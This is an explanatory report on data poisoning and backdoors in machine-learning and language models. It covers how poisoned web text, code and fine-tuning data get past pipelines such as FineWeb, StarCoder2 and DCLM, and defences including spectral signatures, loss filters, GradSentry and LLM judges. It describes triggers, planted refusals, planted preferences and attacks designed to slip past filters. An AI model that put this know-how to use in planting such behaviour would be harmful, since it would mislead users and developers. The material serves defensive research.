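| Rules on addresses, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 288 |
| English detector and a test for common words | 40.4% | 116 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 55 |

The quality filter is a small classifier trained to recognise good text, so not all the removals were due to handcrafted rules. A check for duplicate documents made no difference, probably because it compares whole pages and the pages around the comments were all different.

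The filters kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and only slightly more, 7.2%, of pages with ordinary ones. If 1% of all pages with comments contained a planted one, the filters would reduce that share only to 0.77%. Pages with planted comments mostly failed for reasons unrelated to the planted text, such as being too short or not in English.

A rule designed for this attack could do better. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before the other filters run, or holding them to stricter standards than the main text. Removing comments from the tomato page would delete the false claim and five genuine comments but leave the article intact. Much more would be lost on a discussion forum, where the comments are the content. They also suggest comparing successive crawls of the same page and treating newly added user text with more suspicion, or giving less weight to pages that let anyone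 post, which is a simple use of provenance. In a sample of about 373,000 pages with comments, 23% let people comment without an account.

Rewriting documents also works well against poison that depends on exact wording, but it works poorly against persuasion. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages to improve their style, and Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger survived in 6.7%. False claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase preserves meaning.

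### Checks on code

Rules should work better on code, since programs follow a strict grammar and security engineers have catalogued many common faults. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models that write programs, describes filters that search training code for known exploits and unsafe functions. It also finds no widely adopted security standard for such data, so each developer must trust the supplier or devise its own checks.

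*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested one such check. Each training example paired a short description of a programming task with Python code that carried it out. The poisoned examples kept the description but replaced the secure code with code that did the same job and had a security hole. There was no trigger to search for.

Improta scanned the examples with Semgrep, a static analysis tool that compares code with written patterns for well-known types of vulnerability. The planted faults belonged to catalogued types, which favoured the tool, but it still missed some poisoned examples and flagged some clean ones. This is probably because a pattern can match a risky function call, but whether the call is dangerous often depends on where its input comes from, which a short training example may not show.

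Semgrep looks for security faults, whereas the usual rules for preparing code check for tidiness. StarCoder2, a family of open code models, has a public pipeline that removes markup, near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this pipeline on code that someone had deliberately made faulty.

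The code came from Poison Fountain, a web service whose developer wants to disrupt AI training. Website owners who object to AI companies' crawlers can connect their sites to the service, which then sends the crawlers newly generated text and code with errors. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from it in August 2026. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 322 by hand, because language models' judgments matched those of human reviewers too poorly to replace them. Of the 164 code samples, 66.5% had at least one defect. Most of the defects were misused functions or broken logic. For example, one program had two branches swapped, so it saved nothing when there was data to save.

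The StarCoder2 pipeline let through 93.6% of the faulty code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Among the audited samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The pipeline was therefore nearly useless for separating good code from bad, which is unsurprising because it doesn't test whether a program works.

Stricter rules would not have helped much. Almost all of the faulty code (99.7%) was grammatically valid. A check for imported components that don't exist would have flagged 10.0% of the real code and 3.0% of the poisoned code, partly because real programs often refer to private components that nobody else has.

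Zhang and colleagues also considered searching for the errors themselves, but a blocklist can't work because every error they had confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. They then tried an allowlist of names known to be genuine, built from half of a large code collection. It wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half.

These results apply to code that has already reached a public repository, where StarCoder2 gets its data. The researchers did not train a model on the faulty code, so they don't know how much damage it would do. The errors are all different and share no trigger, so they are closer to an indiscriminate attack than to a backdoor, and 250 such files would probably have little effect on a large model.

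### Text that looks right

For text, the outcome depended heavily on the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt three public ones and ran several kinds of material through them. FineWeb and C4 use mostly handcrafted rules, while DCLM adds a learned quality classifier at the end. The share of documents that survived was:

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty text from Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
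| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM appears to have stopped the poison, but it removed real documentation and ordinary web pages just as thoroughly. Most Poison Fountain text imitates software manuals, so the comparison with real documentation matters. A single rule about format caused 97.2% of the removals of faulty text, and it removed genuine manuals even more often. Whether a document survived depended on its format, not its errors. Of the 158 text samples that people checked, FineWeb's rules kept 27, and 23 of those were defective.

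The rules did better against nonsense. Some websites use crawler traps, programs that generate endless linked pages to waste a crawler's time. Zhang and colleagues tested the output of two of these, Nepenthes and Iocaine, and no pipeline let through more than 6.7% of it. Iocaine's pages consist of little more than titles and links, so basic format rules caught most of them. Nepenthes strings together plausible phrases that make no sense as a whole. Almost all of its pages passed the basic rules, but later stages removed most of them.

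Learned quality classifiers judge text more flexibly than a word count does, but two of them favored the faulty text over real web text. A classifier that rates the educational value of web pages gave the faulty text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for FineWeb's own text. The DCLM classifier, applied directly, rated 42.6% of the faulty text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Both classifiers had learned to recognize good writing, and a confident manual reads as good writing even if it contains a wrong version number.

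All this concerns faulty text whose effect on models is unknown. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested poison that earlier researchers had shown to work:

- 445 film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, meant to mislead a model that classifies reviews
- 180 examples for planting insecure suggestions in a model that completes code
- 2,000 examples for a backdoor that makes a chatbot answer harmful requests

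Each poisoned example had a clean original for comparison. Across all the filters and pipelines, the survival rates of the two versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version survived more often. The rare word in the reviews did not change survival in any of the three text pipelines. It lowered survival, by 3.4 points, only when the researchers added a test of how predictable the text is, which those pipelines leave out.

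Some of the material has already reached real datasets. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl saved 564 different documents from three sites that serve deliberately bad text or code. Fourteen came from Poison Fountain, and all ten code files among them passed the StarCoder2 rules. Zhang and colleagues also searched two of the 2025 crawls in FineWeb, with 443 million documents, and found one page from Nepenthes. That is a tiny amount, and the sites' operators had announced them publicly.

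Because the sites were public, a blocklist of three addresses would have stopped all 564 documents. It would have worked where the content rules failed because rewording a document takes an attacker almost no effort, while getting a new address or account takes some. A limit on contributions per account has the same advantage. If a developer accepts at most 20 examples a day from one account, an attacker needs 13 accounts to plant 250 in a day, however well written the examples are.

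### Limits on the model

Suppose that a clinic trains a model to score patients' risk of heart disease. Doctors know that smoking more does not lower the risk, so the developer can require that the score never fall as the number of cigarettes rises. This is a **monotonic constraint**. If *f* is the score and *xⱼ* the number of cigarettes a day, then for two patients who are otherwise identical,

*if x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ, then f(x′) ≥ f(x)*

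In a linear model, this means the weight for cigarettes can't be negative. A program that builds decision trees can enforce the same rule by rejecting any branch that would give heavier smokers a lower score.

Clean data might produce a weight of 0.04, which adds 0.8 to the score of someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day. An attacker plants records of heavy smokers with healthy hearts, and the weight falls to −0.02. Smoking now reduces that person's score by 0.4, so the score is 1.2 too low. With the constraint, training settles on a weight of zero and the score is 0.8 too low. The constraint prevents a third of the error and ensures that no amount of poison can make smoking lower the score, but the attacker has still removed smoking's effect on it.

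A constraint like this also requires an expert who knows whether more of the input raises or lowers the risk. Body weight would be a poor candidate, because being very underweight and being very overweight both carry risks. If the attacker's backdoor is triggered by another input, such as an unusual postcode, the rule about cigarettes still holds but does not stop the backdoor from lowering the score.

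A language model has no separate input for cigarettes, so developers have to apply rules to what it writes. Alber and colleagues tried this with medical answers in a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. They replaced some of a model's training data with medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, replacing as little as 0.001% significantly increased the risk of medical harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the study, reports a 4.8% rise in harmful answers. The model's scores on standard language tests did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

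The researchers' defence was to check the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program can look up the claims in an answer and flag any that the graph does not support. The review reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the detection rate *R* with the precision *P*, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

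*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

Solving for *P* gives about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The check did much better than the web-text rules did against planted comments, and it works without anyone knowing what the attacker planted or where. It succeeds because it compares claims with an outside record of what is true, which no test of length or punctuation can do.

Such a record exists for only a few subjects, and it has to be kept up to date, because a correct claim about a new drug will look false until someone adds the drug to the graph. The check also misses 8.1% of harmful content, which still reaches the reader, and anyone who uses the model without the check gets all the harmful content.

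## Can statistics pick out poisoned examples?

A knowledge graph can catch false medical claims because it is an outside record of what is true. Most subjects have no such record, but a statistical filter doesn't need one. It turns every example into numbers, calculates what is usual for the dataset and removes the examples that deviate most. Because it doesn't judge meaning, nearly the same method works on emails, photographs and code. But the poisoned examples are already in the dataset, so they affect what the filter treats as usual.

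### Distance, neighbours and loss

An example's features are the numbers that describe it. For an email they might be word counts, and for a picture they are usually the list of numbers that a trained model computes from it. The simplest filter averages the features of all examples with the same label to find the centre of that class, then measures how far each example lies from the centre:

*s = ‖x − μ‖ = √((x₁ − μ₁)² + (x₂ − μ₂)² + …)*

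Here *x* is the example's list of features and *μ* is the centre. Suppose the only features are the number of times "meeting" and "offer" appear in a message, and messages labelled "wanted" contain "meeting" twice and "offer" once on average. A message that contains each word once is at a distance of 1 from the centre, and one that contains each word five times is at √(3² + 4²) = 5. The developer sorts the messages by distance and removes, say, the farthest 5%.

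Filtering examples by their distance from the centre of their class works poorly when the class consists of separate groups. Wanted mail might include family letters and invoices, with the centre in the empty space between them. A poisoned message placed there would look more normal than most real ones. A nearest-neighbour filter avoids this problem by measuring the distance from each example to a nearby one, such as its fifth-nearest neighbour. An invoice lies close to other invoices, so it passes however far it is from the centre. Another version counts how many of an example's neighbours have a different label, which helps against false labels.

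A loss filter trains a model on the whole dataset and removes the examples the model fits worst. For a classifier, the loss on an example is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the label in the dataset. If an attacker relabels a junk message as "wanted", a model that has learned from thousands of similar messages labelled "spam" might give "wanted" a probability of only 2%, for a loss of 3.9. A message whose label gets a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1. A model that trains for long enough may learn the false labels too, which would lower their loss.

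### Reject On Negative Impact

These scores measure how unusual an example is, which is not the same as how much harm it does. Reject On Negative Impact, a method from research on spam filters, measures the harm directly. The developer needs a small training set *T* that is known to be clean and a second clean set for testing. For each new example *x*, the developer then:

1. trains a model on *T* and measures its accuracy on the test set
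2. trains another model on *T* plus *x* and measures its accuracy on the same test set
3. computes *impact = accuracy(T ∪ {x}) − accuracy(T)*
4. rejects *x* if the impact is too negative.

If the first model sorts 960 of 1,000 test messages correctly and the second only 948, the impact is −1.2 percentage points. If clean messages rarely change accuracy by more than half a point, the developer would reject this message.

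Each candidate needs its own training run. At one second per run, testing 100,000 messages would take about 28 hours, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a language model that takes weeks to train. The method also detects only harm that shows up on the test set, so it would miss the "plimberwick" backdoor.

Many attacks work only when enough poisoned examples are present, as in the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, so adding a single poisoned example to a clean set would probably have no measurable effect. A developer could test candidate examples in batches instead, but would still miss poison like that of Clarke and colleagues, which takes effect only when mixed with clean data.

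### Spectral signatures

Poisoned examples that plant a backdoor usually have something in common, and this can give them away. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this idea. A trigger predicts the attacker's label very reliably, so a model that trains on the poisoned data learns to respond to it strongly. This moves the features of all the poisoned examples in the same direction, away from those of the clean examples. The filter works as follows:

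1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including the poison.
2. Take all examples with one label, collect their features from one of the model's last layers, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction *v* in which the resulting vectors vary most.
4. Give each example the score *τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²*, where *rᵢ* is its feature vector and *r̄* the average. This is the squared projection of the centred vector on the main direction.
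5. Repeat for the other labels, remove the examples with the highest scores, and train a new model from scratch.

In an invented example, ten messages are labelled "wanted", but an attacker planted two of them, both containing the word "plimberwick". Each message has two features, and the average of all ten is (2, 2).

| Messages | Features | After subtracting the average | Distance from centre | Spectral score |
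|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 poisoned | (6, 2) | (4, 0) | 4.0 | 16 |
| 1 clean but unusual | (1, 7) | (−1, 5) | 5.1 | 1 |
| 5 ordinary | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2 ordinary | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | 1.0 | 1 |

The squares of the centred first features add up to 40, and those of the second features to 30. Because the two features are uncorrelated and the first varies more, the main direction is that of the first feature, *v* = (1, 0). A poisoned message scores (4 × 1 + 0 × 0)² = 16, and the unusual clean message scores (−1 × 1 + 5 × 0)² = 1. A filter based on distance would remove the unusual clean message first, whereas the spectral score ranks both poisoned messages highest.

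The method fails if something else causes more variation than the poison does. If the unusual message's second feature were 9 instead of 7, the main direction would turn almost entirely towards that feature. The poisoned messages would then score about 0.6, which is lower than the scores of six of the eight clean messages.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 small training pictures for each of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Adding as few as 250 pictures with a small mark and a false label made a model misclassify more than 90% of marked test pictures. After filtering and retraining, this error rate was within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. The same calculation on the raw pixels did not work, because only the trained model's features made the mark stand out.

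The developer has to estimate the amount of poison, because the filter removes one and a half times the largest number of poisoned examples that the developer expects. The theory also favours the defender more when poison is common. Tran and colleagues proved that the main direction separates the two groups if

*‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε*

where the left side is the squared distance between the groups' averages, *σ²* is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and *ε* is the poisoned share. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the averages need to be about 11*σ* apart. At 0.1% they need to be 77*σ* apart, and at 0.00016%, the share in the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, more than 1,900*σ*. The filter may still work when the distance is smaller, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, rare poison has to differ much more from clean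 data before the theorem offers any assurance.

The filter also depends on the poison having distinctive features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned pictures that had correct labels and features close to those of clean pictures. Each test had 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and the filter flagged 135. It found none of the poisoned pictures in most tests and nearly half of them in one, although the researchers had specified which class to search. Flagging 135 pictures at random would have caught about 17. Spectral and clustering filters also failed against the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted in language models.

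The idea has nevertheless spread beyond images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same steps for models of code, where poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to give attacks a 100% success rate.

### Poison designed to look normal

Many early attacks were easy to filter because their designers had not considered filters. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found that common filters stopped every existing attack they tried, and then designed three attacks that got past those filters.

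They used five filters, based on distance from the class centre, distance only along the line between two class centres, distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, loss, and the main directions of variation. The last is almost the reverse of spectral signatures, because it removes examples that the main directions describe poorly. The attacks were indiscriminate, and the poison was equal to 3% of the clean data. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class before a simple linear classifier trained on the rest.

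| Dataset | Task | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Recognise spam | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | Tell good film reviews from bad | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | Tell pictures of dogs from fish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Tell handwritten ones from sevens | 0.7% | Hardly changed |

About 124 poisoned emails, added to an Enron training set of 4,137, were enough to make the spam classifier's error eight times as large. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and judged an attack by its result against the filter that did best. The classifier for handwritten ones and sevens held up because the two classes are easy to separate, and earlier work had proved a limit on the possible damage in that case.

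Poison can look normal to these filters because an attacker can coordinate many examples. Suppose a filter removes examples that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. A single poisoned example far from the clean data stands out, but six in the same place each have five close neighbours. A group can also get past a filter that removes examples with high loss. Fitting the group lowers the model's total loss noticeably, while fitting one isolated example does little, so the model learns the group and the group's loss falls. A large enough group can change the main directions of variation until they describe the poison well.

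A few per cent of poison can't move the centre of a class very far, so filters based on class centres resist this kind of crowding. But they accept everything within a set distance of the centre, and an attacker who can estimate that limit can place examples just inside it. Many examples that each push the model slightly in the same direction can add up to a large effect. The filter still helps, because without the limit each example could do far more damage.

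Koh and colleagues found that limiting how strongly a model can respond to any single example, a seemingly natural remedy, could make the model more vulnerable. The limit made it harder for the model to fit the small poisoned group.

The experiments assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Real attackers rarely know all this, but *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker who knows the features and the learning method may be able to collect similar data as a substitute. Koh and colleagues studied only classifiers much simpler than today's language models, so their error rates don't apply to language models, although coordinated poison is a problem for both.

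### Poison that is easy to learn

A loss filter works only if poisoned examples are harder to learn than clean ones. With language models, the opposite is often true.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) created poisoned training data that also raised a model's score on a public test, which would give developers a reason to use it. A trigger was meant to make the model choose the first option in multiple-choice questions, label tweets "negative" when judging their sentiment, or refuse harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. Poison made up 2% to 10% of the data, and the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%.

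The researchers measured a loss filter by its **AUROC**, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5. The loss filter scored 0.029 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.000 on the other two tasks. That means almost every poisoned example had a lower loss than almost every clean one, probably because a single fixed response is much easier to learn than thousands of different correct answers.

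A filter that flagged the inputs with the highest perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, did no better. With a false positive rate of at most 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poison in the multiple-choice questions and none in the other tasks. Poisoned tweets were more predictable than clean ones, with a median perplexity of 59 compared with 233.

Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*, so the loss filter would have reached 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000. But the developer would have to know the right direction beforehand, because an incorrectly labelled example can have a high loss and a repeated refusal can have a low one. Removing both extremes would discard more clean data. Wu and colleagues had not adapted their poison to either filter, so an attacker could defeat both without trying to.

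In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), poisoned examples taught a model to refuse questions about chosen groups of people. The researchers tested a loss filter on 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 1% of them poisoned. Removing the half with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poison, about as much as removing half at random would. The poisoned share of the remaining data would have risen slightly, from 1% to 1.04%. Al Mamun and colleagues think the refusals did not have a particularly high loss because the model had already learned to refuse during safety training.

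### How widely a gradient spreads

The gradient describes how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, so it contains much more detail than the loss itself, which is a single number. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to find poisoned fine-tuning examples before training starts.

Their filter computes the gradient for the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a prediction of the next word. This gradient is a large grid of numbers. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition breaks the grid into simple patterns and measures the size of each. The filter keeps the 16 largest and calculates what share *p* of their total size each accounts for. The score is

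*H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16*

The score is 0 if one pattern accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally large. With four patterns, and log 4 in place of log 16, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would give a score of 0.12. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly strengthens what the model has already learned, which concentrates the gradient in a few patterns. A poisoned example has to preserve the normal task and connect the trigger to something new, which spreads the gradient over more of them. The scores therefore tend to form two humps, and the filter places its cut-off in the dip between them.

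The researchers tested the filter on a model with 7 billion parameters and four question-and-answer datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The four triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, words in several parts of the input, and a biblical writing style. In all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, the filter caught every poisoned example and reduced the attack success rate to zero. Without a filter, the rate was between 50% and almost 100%. The detection rate stayed at 100% when the researchers varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%.

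The filter flagged more clean examples in some datasets than in others. On WebQA, the published F1 scores imply that 42% to 46% of the flagged examples were clean. When the datasets contained no poison, the filter flagged 10.6% of WebQA but less than 1% of each of the other three. Each example takes 20 to 50 milliseconds, so checking 100,000 would take between half an hour and an hour and a half. The method has not been tried on pretraining data.

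These results are excellent, but every attack made the model add the same malicious link to its answer. A link unrelated to the question probably leaves an unusually clear mark on the last layer. Zhao and colleagues did not test poison that produces refusals, a biased opinion or a plausible false answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested one attack that they had adapted to the filter. It surrounded the trigger and the link with more ordinary text to make the gradient look more normal, but the filter still caught all the poisoned examples. A stronger attacker could try to create examples that have low scores from the outset. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be difficult, but they did not test it and limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

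### Features that the poison has not changed

Many statistical filters use features from a model trained on the poisoned data. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) investigated how much this weakens the filters. They used an attack that changes 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 and leaves every picture intact. In one version, the trained model mistook 99.7% of trucks for deer when a faint wave pattern covered the picture.

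Dey and Islam applied the same neighbour filter to features from different models. In a harder version of the attack, which made the model mistake dogs for cats, the filter had an AUROC of 0.546 with features from the poisoned model, barely better than chance, because training had adjusted those features to fit the false labels. With features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without the dataset's labels, the AUROC was 0.967. Features from a model trained on the correct labels gave 0.995, but this was only a control, since a developer with correct labels would not need a filter.

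Their best filter compares each picture with the centre of every class:

*score = (highest similarity to any class centre) − (similarity to the centre of its own label)*

A picture of a truck that the attacker labelled "deer" might have a similarity of 0.8 to the truck centre and 0.3 to the deer centre, so its score is the difference, 0.5. A picture scores zero if it is most similar to the centre for its own label. The filter recalculates each centre without the 20% of pictures farthest from it, to limit the influence of false labels.

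The table shows how many clean pictures each filter would delete to catch 90% of the false labels. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and activation clustering splits the pictures with each label into two groups.

| Filter | Features from | Trucks as deer | Dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Poisoned model | 14,382 | 29,393 |
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned model | 11,145 | Never reached 90% |
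| Activation clustering | Poisoned model | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | Poisoned model | 8,555 | Never reached 90% |
| Class centres | DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |

A real developer doesn't know when a filter has reached 90%, so Dey and Islam also set cut-offs without knowing this and trained new models on the remaining pictures. Removing 2,981 pictures with the class-centre filter reduced the truck attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. Accuracy on normal pictures rose from 89.5% to 92.2%, close to the 92.6% of a model trained on correct labels. For dogs and cats, removing 2,728 pictures reduced the attack's success rate from 94.7% to 24.3%. A clean model also mistakes about 6% of these dogs for cats, so the backdoor caused most of the 24.3%, but not all of it.

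DINOv2 did not improve every filter. With its features, the AUROC of activation clustering within the target class fell from 0.903 to 0.122 on the dogs and cats. Activation clustering ignores labels and searches for a group of examples that the model responds to differently, and that group exists only if the model has learned the trigger. Developers should therefore match the features to the filter. Features from a poisoned model can help reveal a trigger, but a filter that checks labels needs features from a model that did not learn from those labels.

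A high AUROC was a poor guide to safety. On the dogs and cats, Confident Learning, a well-known method for finding wrong labels, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-centre filter (0.959 against 0.951). But when each removed 2,728 pictures, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-centre filter. AUROC reflects the whole ranking, while a developer deletes only the top of it, and the top of Confident Learning's ranking contained about half as many false labels as the top of the class-centre filter's.

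Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the filter's own scoring program, so that the attacker could choose label changes that would not look suspicious. On the dogs and cats, the class-centre filter now caught only 1.4% of the false labels, while the cruder neighbour filter caught 58.5% of the same ones. With an equally strict limit on suspicious scores, the attacker could get only 5 false labels past the neighbour filter, compared with 579 past the class-centre filter. The neighbour filter counts disagreements among 20 neighbours, so its score has few possible values, which gives an attacker little room for fine adjustments.

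Avoiding the filter made the attack much weaker, though. In a further test, the developer removed 5% of the data with the class-centre filter, and the adapted attack succeeded about 24% of the time. Without any filter, it would have succeeded only four or five percentage points more often, while the original attack would have succeeded nearly 95% of the time. In this case, the filter helped mainly by forcing the attacker to give up the most effective false labels. An attacker who could choose the false labels might lose less, since this one could choose only which pictures to relabel.

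The study used only one image dataset and one type of trigger. DINOv2 was trained on web pictures similar to those in CIFAR-10, and it classifies CIFAR-10 images with 96% accuracy without further training. Its features may be much less useful for medical scans or satellite pictures, where a developer might not have a suitable unpoisoned model.

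## Can a second AI model read the data and remove the poison?

A statistical filter can measure how unusual a sentence is, but not whether it is true. An AI filter trained on a large part of the internet can often recognise an insecure password check or dangerous medical advice, even when the words, length and layout are ordinary. However, it can only detect problems that are visible in the text, and it is itself a learned model that can be wrong.

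### Classifiers, judges and rewriters

A classifier learns from documents labelled "keep" or "remove". It then estimates the probability that each new document belongs in the "remove" group, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. Classifiers are usually small and fast, but somebody has to collect the labelled examples, and poison that looks nothing like them may get through. *SafeTune* (2026) uses this design to protect models that write code for computer chips, where poison can add a hidden malicious circuit to a design that passes the usual tests. One network examines how the parts of the circuit connect, and a separate classifier examines the wording of the request.

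An LLM judge needs no labelled examples. The developer writes an instruction, such as "flag comments that promote a product", and the model returns a verdict or a score for each example. Writing a new instruction takes minutes, whereas retraining a classifier requires new data. But a judge costs much more per document than a classifier, and the accuracy of its verdicts depends on how well the developer has guessed what the attacker wants.

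A rewriter rephrases every example, and the developer trains on the new versions. Rewriting should break up an exact trigger wherever it occurs, so nobody has to find the poison. This method has no false positive rate because it doesn't classify examples as clean or poisoned, but it changes every clean example a little.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a judge with 70 billion parameters would need about 7 × 10²² operations to read 500 billion tokens of web text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on slightly more text than that, and each training run took about 3.1 × 10²² operations. Reading the data with such a judge would have taken more than twice as much computation as training a model on it.

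O'Brien and colleagues used a two-stage pipeline that needed less compute. They wanted to keep their models from learning certain facts about biology, a harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

1. A program searched each document for 6,178 technical terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. This settled the matter for 91.6% of the 410 million web documents.
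2. A small classifier read the other 8.4%, about 35 million documents. It divided long documents into chunks and rejected a document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

A large language model compiled the list of terms from 15,231 scientific papers, and the classifier was trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Building and running the pipeline took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. Just over half of that was used to generate training documents for the classifier.

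This arrangement differs from the two filters in a row described earlier, where the second filter checks whatever the first lets through and can make up for its misses. Here the second stage checks only what the first has flagged. It can rescue good documents, but it never sees a bad one that the word search missed. The detection rate of the whole pipeline is

*d = d₁ × d₂*

where *d₁* is the detection rate of the word search and *d₂* is the share of unwanted documents reaching the classifier that it rejects. In a test, the word search flagged 98.2% of unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were really unwanted. If the classifier rejected 90% of the unwanted ones, the pipeline would catch about 88%.

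To miss as little as possible, O'Brien and colleagues had the classifier reject any document with a score above 0.0105, or a probability of about 1%. In the last and most carefully chosen part of the training data, the word search flagged 9.4% of documents and the classifier rejected 5.0%. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier rejected 2.0%.

They then tested the trained models on questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. In one version the prompt included all four options, and in the other it included only the question. For the second version, the researchers checked which of the four answers the model rated most likely.

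| Filter | Unwanted knowledge, options shown | Unwanted knowledge, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word search alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word search, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and their general knowledge hardly changed. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times as many as models with other kinds of protection. They could still use information about it when a question included it.

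This pipeline removed unwanted knowledge, not planted poison. Biologists had no reason to disguise the subject of their papers, whereas an attacker would avoid the listed terms if possible. A small miss rate also matters more with poison. A model that sees 2% of the papers on a subject learns little about it, but if an attacker planted 15,000 documents, a filter that catches 98.2% would miss about 270, and 250 were enough for Souly and colleagues to plant a backdoor.

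O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, and less well for general tendencies. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a planted preference for one company may be harder to filter out than a planted fact about a drug.

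### Obvious poison and subtle poison

Draganov and colleagues tested AI filters on easy and difficult poison. Their LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini, first looked through up to 1,000 examples and listed suspicious themes. It then checked every example against that list.

One test used a well-known backdoor dataset whose trigger is the made-up word "BadMagick". The judge caught 100% of the poisoned examples, with a false positive rate of 6.0%. The false positives were harmful examples without the trigger, so a developer might want to remove them anyway. But a simple filter for unusually frequent words also caught 100%, with no false positives. Reading for meaning helped more on another poisoned dataset, about Israeli dishes, where the word filter caught nothing and a judge given a description of the attack caught every poisoned example.

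The difficult poison consisted of ordinary questions with short, unremarkable answers that together made a model favour a chosen religion, politician or country. Draganov and colleagues tried each filter in two versions. The uninformed version knew only that the data might contain poison. The informed judge received the target and a full description of the attack, and the informed word filter had a clean version of the same dataset for comparison. The table shows detection rates:

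| Planted preference | Word filter, uninformed | Word filter, informed | Judge, uninformed | Judge, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 4.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Joseph Stalin | 4.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.1% | 5.4% | 1.2% | 5.8% |

No filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a larger share than in any poisoned dataset. The informed judge removed examples with some link to the target. When the target was the United Kingdom, these included a question about who wrote *Jane Eyre* and a party checklist that mentioned "bin liners".

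Draganov and colleagues then trained four models on the remaining data and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. The attack success rate is the share of answers that named the target, averaged over the four models and four targets.

| Treatment of the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 55.7% |
| Uninformed judge | 53.3% |
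| Informed judge | 47.7% |
| Rewriting of every answer | 35.9% |
| Training on clean data instead | 0.25% |

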